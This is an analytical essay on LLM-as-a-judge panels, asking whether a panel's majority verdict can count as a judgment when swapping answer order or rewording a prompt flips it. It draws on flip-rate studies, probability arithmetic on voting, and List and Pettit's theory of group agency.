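# Framing invariance as a condition for ascribing judgments to a panel of language models

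## What a panel's verdict is and what would make it a judgment

A judge model is a language model used to evaluate or compare pieces of work, usually the output of other language models. Developers use judge models to rank models, fill public leaderboards and produce results for training new models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Each judge model has its quirks, so some evaluators put the same question to several and combine the answers, most often by majority vote. A panel is a set of judge models together with the rule that combines their outputs, and the panel's verdict is the output of that rule on one run. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses the majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It defends treating that majority as "a stable measurement" because the three models often agree and noise changes the results little.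 Neither fact establishes how the same models would vote if the question were worded differently.

Suppose three judge models compare two answers, A and B, to one question. The evaluator shows A first, and the majority picks "the first". The evaluator then shows B first, changes nothing else, and the majority picks "the first" again. These votes would produce that result:

| | A shown first | B shown first |
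|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | "first" (A) | "first" (B) |
| Model 2 | "first" (A) | "first" (B) |
| Model 3 | "first" (A) | "second" (A) |
| Panel's verdict | "first" (A) | "first" (B) |

The panel picks the same slot in both orders, so its answer changes from A to B. The left-hand column is unanimous, so an evaluator who ran only that order would have reported the strongest result a panel can give, even though only Model 3 chose the same answer in both orders.

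A judgment is more than a verdict because it is an attitude of accepting or rejecting a proposition (here, that A is better than B), and this attitude explains and predicts more than one output. It is very doubtful whether this panel has such an attitude towards A and B.

### Framing invariance

A presentation is the order and wording in which a question and its candidates reach the panel. Write q for a question in one presentation, and p(q) for the same question after a change p, such as a swap of the two answers or a rewording. Write c(q) for the panel's verdict on q, named by content: "A", "B" or "tie", never "the first". The panel is framing-invariant over a set P of changes if

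c(p(q)) = c(q) for every p in P.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) similarly defines a position flip by which answer is chosen, not by its slot. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a function J(Q, A, B) that equals 1 if the judge rates the answer listed first as better, −1 if it rates it as worse and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge must therefore satisfy J(Q, A, B) = −J(Q, B, A). The panel in the table fails this condition because it returns 1 both times.

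Some rewordings also reverse the labels. If the evaluator asks which answer is worse instead of which is better, an invariant panel that used to return A should now return B, so one has to translate the labels before comparing verdicts. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) study equivalent rewritings of a prompt in general, and they undo each rewriting's effect on the answer labels before comparing.

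The definition is only as good as the choice of P. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) treats two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them that way. The choice should then be the same even when the person doesn't reflect. This criterion is easy to apply to the order of two answers, since hardly anyone would think an answer better because it came first. It is harder to apply to wording, because "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer would you rather receive?" may or may not be the same question. Applying it to a panel is also awkward, because it relies on the chooser's own reflection, and whether the panel has a point of view to reflect from is the question in dispute. In practice, the person who sets the question has to decide what belongs in P, and should do so before seeing the verdicts.

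Framing invariance depends on what the panel *would* return under presentations nobody has tried, so neither a single run nor repeats of it can establish it. Suppose two panels each return A in 60% of runs when A comes first. When B comes first, the first panel always returns A and the second never does. Averaged over the two orders, the first panel returns A in 80% of runs and the second returns B in 70%. Runs with A first cannot distinguish the two panels, however many there are. Tahmasebi and Weber prove more generally that no procedure that samples only the original presentation can recover the decision that the average over all presentations would give, however many samples it takes. If two such cases are equally likely, the procedure errs at least half the time.

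Two candidates can be presented in only two orders, so running the panel on both covers every order. The number of possible wordings is unlimited, so matching verdicts on any finite set of them can't prove invariance for every wording, though one genuine flip is enough to refute it.

### Flips and noise

Judge models often sample their output at random, so the same prompt can yield different verdicts on different runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, therefore defines a judging trial as a stochastic mapping from the question, the two answers, the prompt template and the settings to an output. For a panel of such models, the equation above should hold between probabilities, meaning that the chance that the verdict is A must be the same under every presentation in P.

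Two quite different panels can both look inconsistent when each is run once with the answers in each order. A panel that returns A in 70% of runs, whatever the order, will give two different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though it is framing-invariant and only noisy. If a panel instead picks whichever answer comes first in 70% of runs, its two verdicts will differ 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and it is sensitive only to position.

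*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test based on how often a judge's verdict reverses when the two answers swap order. If the judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability p, independently each time, its verdict reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If it instead picks a particular slot with probability q, whatever the answers are, the reversal probability is q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than one half. A reversal rate well above 50% therefore cannot be noise around a stable preference, and the paper reports a rate of 55.4% across the separate verdicts of four judge models. A rate below 50% is ambiguous on its own.

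The direct way to separate noise from order effects is to repeat the identical presentation and then swap the order. Shaik and colleagues did this for four small judge models on 100 pairs, with random sampling turned off. Repetition changed no verdicts, so the 19 to 47 verdicts per model that changed after swapping were framing flips. Yagubyan shuffled the order between repeated trials, so his average flip rate of 13.6% mixes noise with order effects.

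Repeatability can even mislead, because a judge that always picks slot A would score perfectly on self-agreement across repeated runs while having the largest possible position bias (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026, *Reliability without Validity*). Evaluators also disagree about which flips count as noise. *Framing Matters* (2026) treats flips under mere paraphrase as a noise baseline and counts only the excess as an effect of framing. That is sensible for isolating the effect of a loaded description, but by the definition above, a systematic flip under a harmless paraphrase is already a failure of invariance.

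### Three charges against a panel that flips

Someone who learns that a panel flips may object that it is unreliable, meaning that its verdicts are wrong too often to trust. They may also object that it is irrational, meaning that its attitudes do not fit together as they should, or that it has no judgment on the matter at all. People confuse these objections, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

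A panel can apparently have judgments without being reliable or rational. Suppose a panel compares three answers, A, B and C, to a medical question. In every order and under every wording, it prefers A to B because A is more thorough, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. If physicians would rank C first, B second and A last, the panel is wrong on two of the three comparisons, so it is clearly unreliable. Its preferences are also circular, which is a standard example of irrationality. Anyone who knows the three verdicts and the reasons for them can still predict what the panel will return under a new order or wording, so it seems plainly false that the panel has no judgment on these comparisons.

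Both halves of the example have counterparts in real measurements. Shaik and colleagues found that verdicts which survived the swap matched the benchmark's reference answer only 60 to 69% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine judge models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% expected if their errors were independent. These are failures of accuracy, and they don't show whether the panel's verdict would have changed under another presentation. Feng and colleagues score circular preferences separately from flips, by counting how many pairwise preferences would have to change to give a consistent ranking. They attribute much of the inconsistency to what they call situational preference, in which a judge model applies one criterion to one pair of answers and another to the next. When they had judge models write one rubric per question and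 apply it to every pair, flips fell by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. This modest improvement fits the idea that some incoherent judges have criteria but fail to keep them fixed from pair to pair.

A panel can also score well without having any judgment. Norman and colleagues note that the correct answers in RewardBench, a set of paired responses for testing judges, were all in the first position, and they randomised the positions for their own study. On the unshuffled set, a rule that always chose the first response, without reading either one, would have been right every time.

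### The deflationary view, and what a judgment adds

One reply is that a verdict is only the output of a function, and a function can produce an output without believing anything, as a kitchen scale does when it gives a weight. The definitions that Feng and colleagues and Yagubyan give would support this reply, since neither mentions an attitude. On this deflationary view, a position flip is a fault in an instrument, to correct or tolerate, and saying that the panel "has no judgment" is no criticism, because nobody should have expected it to have one.

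For many uses this is enough. If a developer wants a leaderboard that tracks human preferences, accuracy is what counts. Flips are still a fault on this view, just as a scale is faulty if it gives a different weight when the bag is turned round. The view is also weaker than the claim that language models *cannot* have beliefs because they only predict text, though people sometimes confuse the two. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the stronger claim infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. They accept that models may still turn out to have nothing worth calling a belief.

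Ascribing a judgment to a panel helps an evaluator predict its other verdicts. If the panel judges A better because B contains an arithmetical error, the evaluator can expect it to choose A after the order is swapped, to choose B when asked which is worse, and to favor A by a smaller margin once the error is corrected. Knowing only that the panel once returned "first" supports none of these predictions. A judgment is also answerable to reasons. If someone shows that B's arithmetic was right after all, that bears on whether the panel should change its verdict. Finally, ascribing a judgment lets a critic disagree with the panel itself. A reader who thinks B is better can dispute the sentence "A is better" whatever produced it, but if the panel would have preferred B in the other order, it has no settled opinion for the reader to disagree with.

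Herrmann and Levinstein want to look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable ones. This is harder with a panel than with a single model, because a panel consists of three separate networks and a vote count, with no single set of activations to examine. Each member's activations may help explain its vote, but the case for ascribing a judgment to the panel itself has to rest largely on the pattern of its verdicts across presentations, which is the kind of evidence Herrmann and Levinstein distrust.

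### Three candidate standards

Under **strict invariance**, a panel judges that A is better only if it returns A under every equivalent presentation (or, if the panel is noisy, returns A with the same probability under each). This standard is simple, and one well-established flip is enough to show that the panel has no such judgment. But Tversky and Kahneman treat invariance as a rule that rational choosers ought to follow, and they document people breaking it. Making it a condition for having an attitude at all is a much stronger claim, which needs a further argument. By this standard, a panel that returned A under 999 wordings and B under one odd paraphrase would have no judgment on the matter, which seems hard to believe.

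**Invariance by degree** is a less strict standard. Herrmann and Levinstein require that rephrasing a sentence should not change the belief one extracts from a model, but they add that coherence comes in degrees, and that the more coherent a representation is, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like. They also report that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs, though Davidson asks for a *largely* coherent system, so even he seems closer to this standard than to the strict one. The standard is vague, because somebody has to decide how much coherence is enough and whether a flip under a plain swap should count as much as a flip under a strained paraphrase.

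The last option is to make **judgments relative to a presentation**. The panel in the opening case would then judge A better when A comes first and B better when B comes first. These judgments would not conflict, just as "it is raining" said in Oslo does not conflict with "it is dry" said in Rome. This option suits cases where changing the presentation brings different considerations into play. But it gives up most of what made judgments worth ascribing, because we can't use a judgment tied to one presentation to predict the panel's verdict under another. It also risks admitting too much, since a rule that always picks the first answer without reading either would count as having a perfectly consistent judgment in each order. The standard therefore needs at least one extra condition, that the content of the answers makes a difference. An evaluator can easily check this by putting gibberish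 in the first slot.

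## How order and wording effects in single models reach the panel's verdict

Any standard of framing invariance matters in practice only if real panels flip their verdicts when the framing changes. A panel's verdict can flip because its members' verdicts do, or because of the voting procedure even when every member is stable. When the order of the options changes, single judge models change their verdicts on about a tenth to almost four fifths of comparisons. A majority vote cancels some of these flips and makes others more frequent.

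### How often a new order changes the verdict

Small models often flip, meaning that they pick a different winner when the two answers are swapped. Shaik and colleagues tested four open judge models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On the full set of 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is verifiably correct, the models flipped on roughly a third to a half of the pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of answers to chat questions, they flipped on 17.2% to 37.9% of pairs. On the JudgeBench pairs that flipped, the verdicts in the original order matched the reference 47 to 51% of the time, compared with 60 to 69% for stable pairs. Exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer on a flipping pair, so a rate near 50% means that neither order was much more accurate than the other, and an evaluator can't fix these verdicts by choosing one order.

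A model's internal activations just before its first verdict partly predict whether swapping the answers will flip that verdict. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on these activations. Given a random pair of answers whose verdict flipped and a random pair whose verdict didn't, the classifier scored the flipping pair higher 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It beat a predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, the lengths of the answers and the first verdict. This doesn't establish that the model uses the same information when it chooses.

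Flip rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers count different things. Feng and colleagues let their judges declare ties and counted a move from a tie to a win as an inconsistency. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did the same in *PRIMEAPE*. They ran twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On average, the judges kept 64.8% of their verdicts after the two answers in each pair swapped places.

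Judges varied widely around that average, and counting ties makes the best ones look less stable than they are. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 kept 83 to 87% of their verdicts. The winner changed from one answer to the other on only 3.3% of decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.1% for GPT-5. Their other changes were into or out of a tie. Ties can also make a judge look more stable than it is, since a judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as stable. Human annotators called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety.

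Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested judge models on 15 disputes that had divided real appeal judges in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The model read the facts and one argument for each side, then had to name the party that should win, with no option to declare a tie. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, GPT-5.1 switched its decision in 13.8 to 17.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.4 to 18.1%, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed.

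*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds results for eight judges on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows an instruction. The table lists these results beside the rates Awuni and colleagues found for their four judges.

| Study | Judges | Lowest rate of change | Highest rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaik and colleagues, JudgeBench | 4 small open models | 31.5% (Qwen3-4B) | 50.4% (Qwen3-1.7B) |
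| Feng and colleagues, 1,120 pairs, ties allowed | 3 small models | 25.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 76.2% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, ties allowed | 12 models | 12.6% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 68.9% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Suttle and Lillis | 20 models or settings | 11.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 57.8% (GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning) |
| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | 8 models | 11.7% (a MiniMax model) | 32.0% (Qwen3-1.7B) |
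| Awuni and colleagues | 4 open models | 42.1% (Qwen 2.5) | 78.8% (Gemma 2) |

The right-hand column consists of small or old models. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-5-nano ran with minimal reasoning. Across the eight judges on LLMBar, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, so the more accurate judges flipped much less. The trend isn't perfect, since Qwen3-8B flipped more often than the smaller Qwen3-4B on JudgeBench. The trend suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 flip less than any judge in the table, but this is an extrapolation, because the newest frontier model there is Gemini 3.1 Pro.

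Norman and colleagues cover slightly newer models with a different measure, how far each judge's rate of choosing the first slot departs from one half. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. A small gap doesn't imply a low flip rate, because a judge can favour the first slot on some pairs and the last slot on others. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had almost no average preference for either slot but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts.

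The flip rate also depends heavily on how close the answers are. Feng and colleagues gave thirteen judges an easy set, with six answers per question from models of very different ability, and a hard set, with all six from one capable model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3% and 43.6%. Twenty graduate students were inconsistent on 14.5% and 33.2% of pairs from a sample of the same questions, but different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order. A judge that looks stable on a leaderboard of very unequal models may therefore flip often when a developer uses it to compare near-identical drafts.

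### Changes of wording

Flips under rewording are harder to measure, because the researcher first has to establish that two prompts describe the same task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether pairs of judge prompts required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. That is high, but a critic could still say that some of the prompts were different questions. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 on the same prompts, so using it instead would probably have hidden the problem.

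*JudgeSense* (2026), which covers 25 judges and four tasks, separates the effect of wording from noise most carefully. It compares how often a judge agrees with itself across paraphrases with how often it does so when the identical prompt is rerun. On factuality, a Claude Haiku judge agreed with itself every time on repeated prompts and 95.6% of the time on paraphrased ones. Rewording reduced agreement for almost every judge and task, usually most when the judge was rating coherence. The losses look smaller on the preference task, where one judge lost 8.1 percentage points but the confidence intervals for several others include zero. These figures suggest that a harmless paraphrase changes a judge's preferences less than swapping the order of the answers does.

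Yagubyan found a larger effect, though in a smaller test. He gave two small OpenAI judges ten questions under two prompt templates, with 20 trials for each combination, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge–question pairs (25%). The second template also included an instruction to work step by step, which arguably changes the procedure as well as the wording. When a judge is split nearly 50–50 on a question, the majority can also differ between two sets of 20 trials by chance. So 25% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of wording alone.

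Prompt wording can change a panel's verdict by changing which models are chosen for it. Mikhailov and colleagues ranked their judges by agreement with human preferences under each of three prompts. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. A developer who chooses the top three judges under one prompt might therefore have chosen a different panel under another.

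### Telling noise from slot-following

Some of the flips in the table could be random variation, and a little algebra shows how much. Let a be the probability that a judge picks answer A when A comes first, and b the probability that it picks A when A comes second. Assume that the two runs are independent and that there are no ties. The verdict reverses if the judge picks A and then B, or B and then A, so the reversal probability is

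R = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = ½ − 2(a − ½)(b − ½).

Both formulas in the test by Awuni and colleagues are special cases. Setting a = b = p gives the noise formula, 2p(1 − p), and setting a = q and b = 1 − q gives the slot-following formula, q² + (1 − q)².

The dividing line between them is 50% because, under the general formula, R is above ½ only when a and b lie on opposite sides of ½, meaning the judge's more likely choice changes with the order. An average over many pairs can exceed 50% only if this happens on at least some of them.

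In the study by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the answers were swapped, far too often to be explained by noise around stable preferences. If it chose the first slot with probability q, independently in each order, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.788, and q is about 0.88 or 0.12. Awuni and colleagues take the first solution because the four judges together chose the first slot 77.8% of the time. This would mean that Gemma 2 picked whichever answer came first in about 88% of its verdicts.

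The figure of 88% assumes that the answers' content had no influence on Gemma 2's choices, which the reversal rate can't establish. A judge that always picks A when A comes first, and picks it 21% of the time when it comes second, would also reverse on about 79% of runs, even though it favours A overall. The test only rules out noise as the whole explanation.

The results for the other three judges in that study are less clear. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 reversed on 47.3% and 42.1% of pairs, which either noise or a mild slot preference could produce. Yi 1.5 reversed on 53.4%, just over the 50% maximum for pure noise without ties. But about 3.4% of the verdicts were ties, and if Yi's share was similar and a move into or out of a tie counts as a reversal, the maximum rises to about 53%. It reaches two thirds when A, B and a tie are all equally likely. Llama 3 8B's 76.2% in the test by Feng and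 colleagues is higher still, so noise can't explain it either.

The same algebra casts doubt on some of the lowest figures in the legal study. As a check on noise, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its usual answer to a dispute when it read no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, did so in 92% of runs and departed from it in 8%. Two independent runs that each depart 8% of the time will disagree with each other in up to 14.7% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Gemini's switch rate was 11.2%, so noise alone could explain all of its switches. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget, noise would explain a rate of at most 5.8% by the same calculation, well below its switch rate of 18.1%. Order seems to have had a real effect there, although only repeating the full prompt, arguments included, would show how noisy either judge was.

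GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning switched in 57.8% of trials, but the party in first place won only 51.3% of the time. A judge that picked the first party with probability 0.513 in every dispute would switch in almost exactly 50% of trials. Unless the excess is due to chance in a fairly small sample, GPT-5-nano must have favoured the first party in some disputes and the second in others, which means order can change a judge's verdicts without giving either position a consistent advantage.

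### What a majority vote does to the flips

Whether a vote removes these flips depends mostly on whether the members share the same bias. In a panel of three, for example, one member might always pick the first answer listed, another might always pick the last, and the third might read the answers and prefer A.

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| First-slot follower | A | B |
| Last-slot follower | B | A |
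| Content-tracking judge | A | A |
| Majority | A | A |

Suppose a panel has three members, one that always picks the answer listed first, one that always picks the answer listed last, and one that judges by content. When the order of answers A and B is swapped, the first two members change their votes in opposite directions, so their votes still cancel and the panel's verdict stays the same. If the member that picks the last answer is replaced by another that picks the first, the majority chooses A when A is listed first and B when B is listed first. The member that judges by content then has no effect on the verdict in either order.

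Suppose a panel has an odd number of members, and each one either votes for whichever answer is in a particular slot or tracks content, voting for the same answer in either order. Let D be the leading answer's margin among the content-tracking members, and let S be the surplus of followers of one slot over followers of the other. The leading answer's overall margin is D + S in one order and D − S in the other, so swapping the answers flips the verdict exactly when S is larger than D. For example, S is 2 in a panel of nine with three first-slot followers, one last-slot follower and five content-tracking members. If the five split 4–1, D is 3 and the verdict stays the same, but if they split 3–2, D is 1 and the verdict flips. Such a panel is therefore most likely to flip on close questions, which are presumably the ones for which an evaluator wanted several opinions.

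Real judges often lean the same way. *WARP* (2026) reports that all five models on its panel, which came from five providers and included Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, favoured whichever answer came first. On a two-option task in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), flips went towards the first option for 22 judges and towards the second for 7. A panel drawn at random from those judges would usually have more members leaning towards the first option than towards the second.

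A judge's lean towards the first or last slot can change with the task, so adding a judge that leans towards the last slot may not balance a panel. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot in both orders on 22.1% of decisions and the last slot in both on 6.7%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite lean when it tested the model on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. Among the samples where order affected its choice, GPT-4o-mini favoured the last slot in 83.0% and the first in 8.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also leaned towards the last slot on those summaries, the former very strongly. A panel of these three models would have had no judge leaning towards the first slot to balance the others, even though the models come from three different companies.

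Option order influences most judges without fully determining their choices, so it helps to work through a panel with probabilities. In an illustration with invented numbers, five independent judges each choose A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Swapping the order changes a single judge's choice with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. A majority needs at least three votes, and the binomial formula gives the probability that A gets them as 0.942 when A comes first and 0.317 when it comes second. The swap therefore changes the panel's verdict with probability 0.942 × 0.683 + 0.058 × 0.317, or about 66%, which makes the panel less stable than a single judge.

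This happens because a majority vote among independent voters moves a probability above one half towards 1 and a probability below one half towards 0. In the example, the two probabilities start on opposite sides of one half, so voting moves them further apart. With 101 such judges, the panel would reverse its verdict about 98% of the time. If each judge instead chose A with probability 0.6 when it came second, both probabilities would be above one half, and voting would reduce reversals from 44% for one judge to 34% for the panel of five. Voting therefore reduces noise, but it makes a reversal more likely when order changes which answer most members are likely to give. The same arithmetic applies to two wordings of a question, and to repeated votes from a single model.

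Real panels show both effects more weakly, because their members' votes aren't independent. If all five judges always voted alike, the panel would reverse 56% of the time, as often as a single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that its nine judges carry only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. That estimate is about errors rather than flips, but it suggests that adding members changes a panel's behaviour less than it would if their votes were independent. Even three independent judges with the probabilities in the example would reverse only 62% of the time. Repeated votes from one model may add very little. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

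Feng and colleagues measured the inconsistency of whole panels and found that voting reduced it a little. On the hard pairs, the members of their stronger panel (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) were inconsistent 28.3% of the time on average, and the panel 24.5%. A weaker panel was inconsistent 40.0% of the time, compared with an average of 45.9% for its members. Some flips evidently cancelled, but these rates include random variation, which voting would reduce even if it did nothing about order. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was inconsistent on 25.0% of the hard pairs, so adding the other two judges reduced inconsistency by only half a percentage point.

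Feng and colleagues also tested ChatEval, a method in which several copies of one model take different roles and debate before giving a verdict. Debate raised inconsistency in three of the four comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, inconsistency rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard ones. With the larger Qwen3-30B, it rose from 18.0% to 26.1% on the easy pairs but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on the hard ones.

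## What theories of group agency require of a group that judges

We need an account of what a group needs in order to judge before we can treat a flip in a panel's verdict as evidence about whether the panel judged anything. Philosophers have developed such accounts for courts, committees and firms. The most influential is by Christian List and Philip Pettit, and its formal core applies with little change to language models that vote.

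List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are (its beliefs), states encoding how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. Somebody who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen is an agent in this sense. List thinks that firms, courts and some robots are too, but that the pedestrians who happen to be on a street are not a group agent. The members of a group agent may disagree a great deal, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

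In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit add that a group has to do all this rationally, not by luck. Its beliefs should fit the evidence and one another, and its actions should fit its beliefs and goals. Getting the beliefs to fit one another is hard for a group that votes.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose an evaluator shows three judge models one answer and tells them that it is acceptable if and only if it is both accurate and complete. They vote as follows:

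| | Accurate? | Complete? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but a panel that takes the majority in each column accepts that the answer is accurate and that it is complete, yet denies that it is acceptable. This contradicts the instruction that all three judges followed. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They generalise it from a legal puzzle about a three-judge court, which must find both a valid contract and a breach before it can hold a defendant liable. In another of their examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss is bearable, but all three reject the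 sacrifice because each doubts a different premise.

Because of the dilemma, a panel's verdict can change with the question even when its members are perfectly stable. The answer fails by two votes to one if the evaluator asks whether it is acceptable, but passes if the evaluator asks about accuracy and completeness and then applies the instruction. A theorem on translation invariance establishes that few voting rules avoid this.

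A more ingenious way of counting the votes won't help either. List and Pettit prove that when the propositions are linked like this, no aggregation rule can meet four conditions at once:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of consistent and complete member judgments.
- Collective rationality: the resulting group judgments are consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: every member counts equally, so it makes no difference who cast which vote.
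- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The table above shows why. "Accurate", "complete" and "not acceptable" each have two votes out of three. Under anonymity and systematicity only the number of votes matters, so the panel must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts the instruction. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to judge the answer inaccurate, incomplete and acceptable, which also contradicts the instruction. Universal domain requires the panel to be able to handle such a table, even if one might never occur.

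List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity. In a premise-based procedure, for example, the panel votes on accuracy and completeness and derives acceptability from the results. The panel then accepts an answer that two of its three members reject, and the employees' group would adopt a conclusion that none of its members believes. List and Pettit treat such differences as a reason to ascribe attitudes to the group itself, since nobody can infer the group's attitude to a proposition from its members' attitudes to that same proposition.

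Judgments in this theory are all or nothing. One can judge that an answer is probably accurate, but can't judge to degree 0.7 that it is accurate. So a noisy panel that returns A in 70% of runs accepts A outright in those runs and rejects it outright in others, and the 70% frequency isn't itself a judgment.

### Robust group rationality

A panel that votes on each proposition separately will often be consistent anyway. If each of the three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on accuracy and completeness, independently of the others, the inconsistent pattern appears in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. An evaluator could therefore watch such a panel for some time without seeing an inconsistency.

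List and Pettit want to exclude this kind of luck. Let J₁, …, Jₙ be the sets of propositions that the members accept, and let F be the aggregation rule. Robust group rationality requires F(J₁, …, Jₙ) to be consistent and complete for *every* combination of consistent and complete member sets. This requirement combines universal domain with consistent and complete group attitudes. The panel that votes column by column fails it even when its verdicts happen to be consistent.

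The philosopher Gerald Gaus contrasted this approach with an "ecological" one, which assesses a procedure by how well it works in the environment where people use it. In their 2012 reply, List and Pettit kept the robustness requirement but let its strength vary with the environment. If accurate answers are nearly always also complete, a panel needs less protection against the pattern in the table.

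They also relaxed completeness in that reply, so that a group may leave some questions open. This makes consistency much easier to achieve. Suppose a panel accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of its members do. If it accepted "accurate", "complete" and "not acceptable", then fewer than a third of the members would have withheld assent from each, so at least one member would have accepted all three, which no consistent member could do. But the panel may then reach no verdict on anything, as in the table, where no proposition has more than two thirds of the votes. List and Pettit had set this solution aside in their book for that reason. Permission to abstain also matters for flips, because a panel could withhold its verdict whenever the two orders of the answers give different results.

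### Whether robustness covers presentations

Universal domain covers variation in what the members think, but not in how the question is presented to them. Let Jᵢ(x) be the set of propositions that member i accepts under presentation x. Robust group rationality requires F(J₁(x), …, Jₙ(x)) to be consistent and complete for each x separately, whereas framing invariance requires it to be the same for all equivalent presentations.

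Neither framing invariance nor robust group rationality implies the other. A panel dominated by first-slot followers flips, but each of its verdicts is consistent by itself. Any panel with an odd number of members that decides a single yes-or-no question by majority vote has robust group rationality, even if it flips on every pair. Conversely, the panel in the table may return the same inconsistent set of verdicts under every presentation.

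So List and Pettit's theory doesn't by itself imply that a panel has no judgment if its verdict flips when the presentation changes. That conclusion requires the further premise that a group's judgments must be robust to such changes. The best reason to accept this premise is List and Pettit's own concern about luck. Many evaluators shuffle the order of the answers at random. If the panel would have favoured B in the other order, its verdict for A was a matter of luck, in much the same sense as consistency that depends on members happening to agree.

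The main example of an agent in *Group Agency*, a simple robot, supports the same conclusion. Pettit returns to it in a later paper, where the robot's task is to set fallen bottles and glasses upright. He requires it to adjust its behaviour to variations in an object's size, shape, distance and direction. Unlike size and shape, distance and direction depend on where the robot is. If a robot righted bottles only when they lay to its left, we would hesitate to say that it had the goal of keeping bottles upright. We would have a similar reason to hesitate before ascribing a judgment to a panel that favours an answer only when it comes first.

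Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, offers a different route to the same demand. He argues that a group's beliefs ought to depend on the group's evidence, not on its members' opinions. He assumes that evidence consists only of truths, and that a given body of evidence supports only one attitude towards each proposition. On these assumptions, a group that follows its evidence will be coherent without a separate rule requiring coherence. The same reasoning applies to flips. The order of two answers is no evidence of their quality, so a panel that followed its evidence would return the same verdict in both orders.

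This argument depends on what counts as the panel's evidence. Lara Buchak and Pettit, whom Hedden is answering, treat the members' majority beliefs as the group's evidence. On this view, a new order that changes the votes also changes the evidence, so the panel is not at fault for flipping. Hedden objects that a majority can believe a falsehood, and a falsehood can't be evidence if evidence has to be true. The objection seems right for panels, whose task is to assess the answers rather than the votes.

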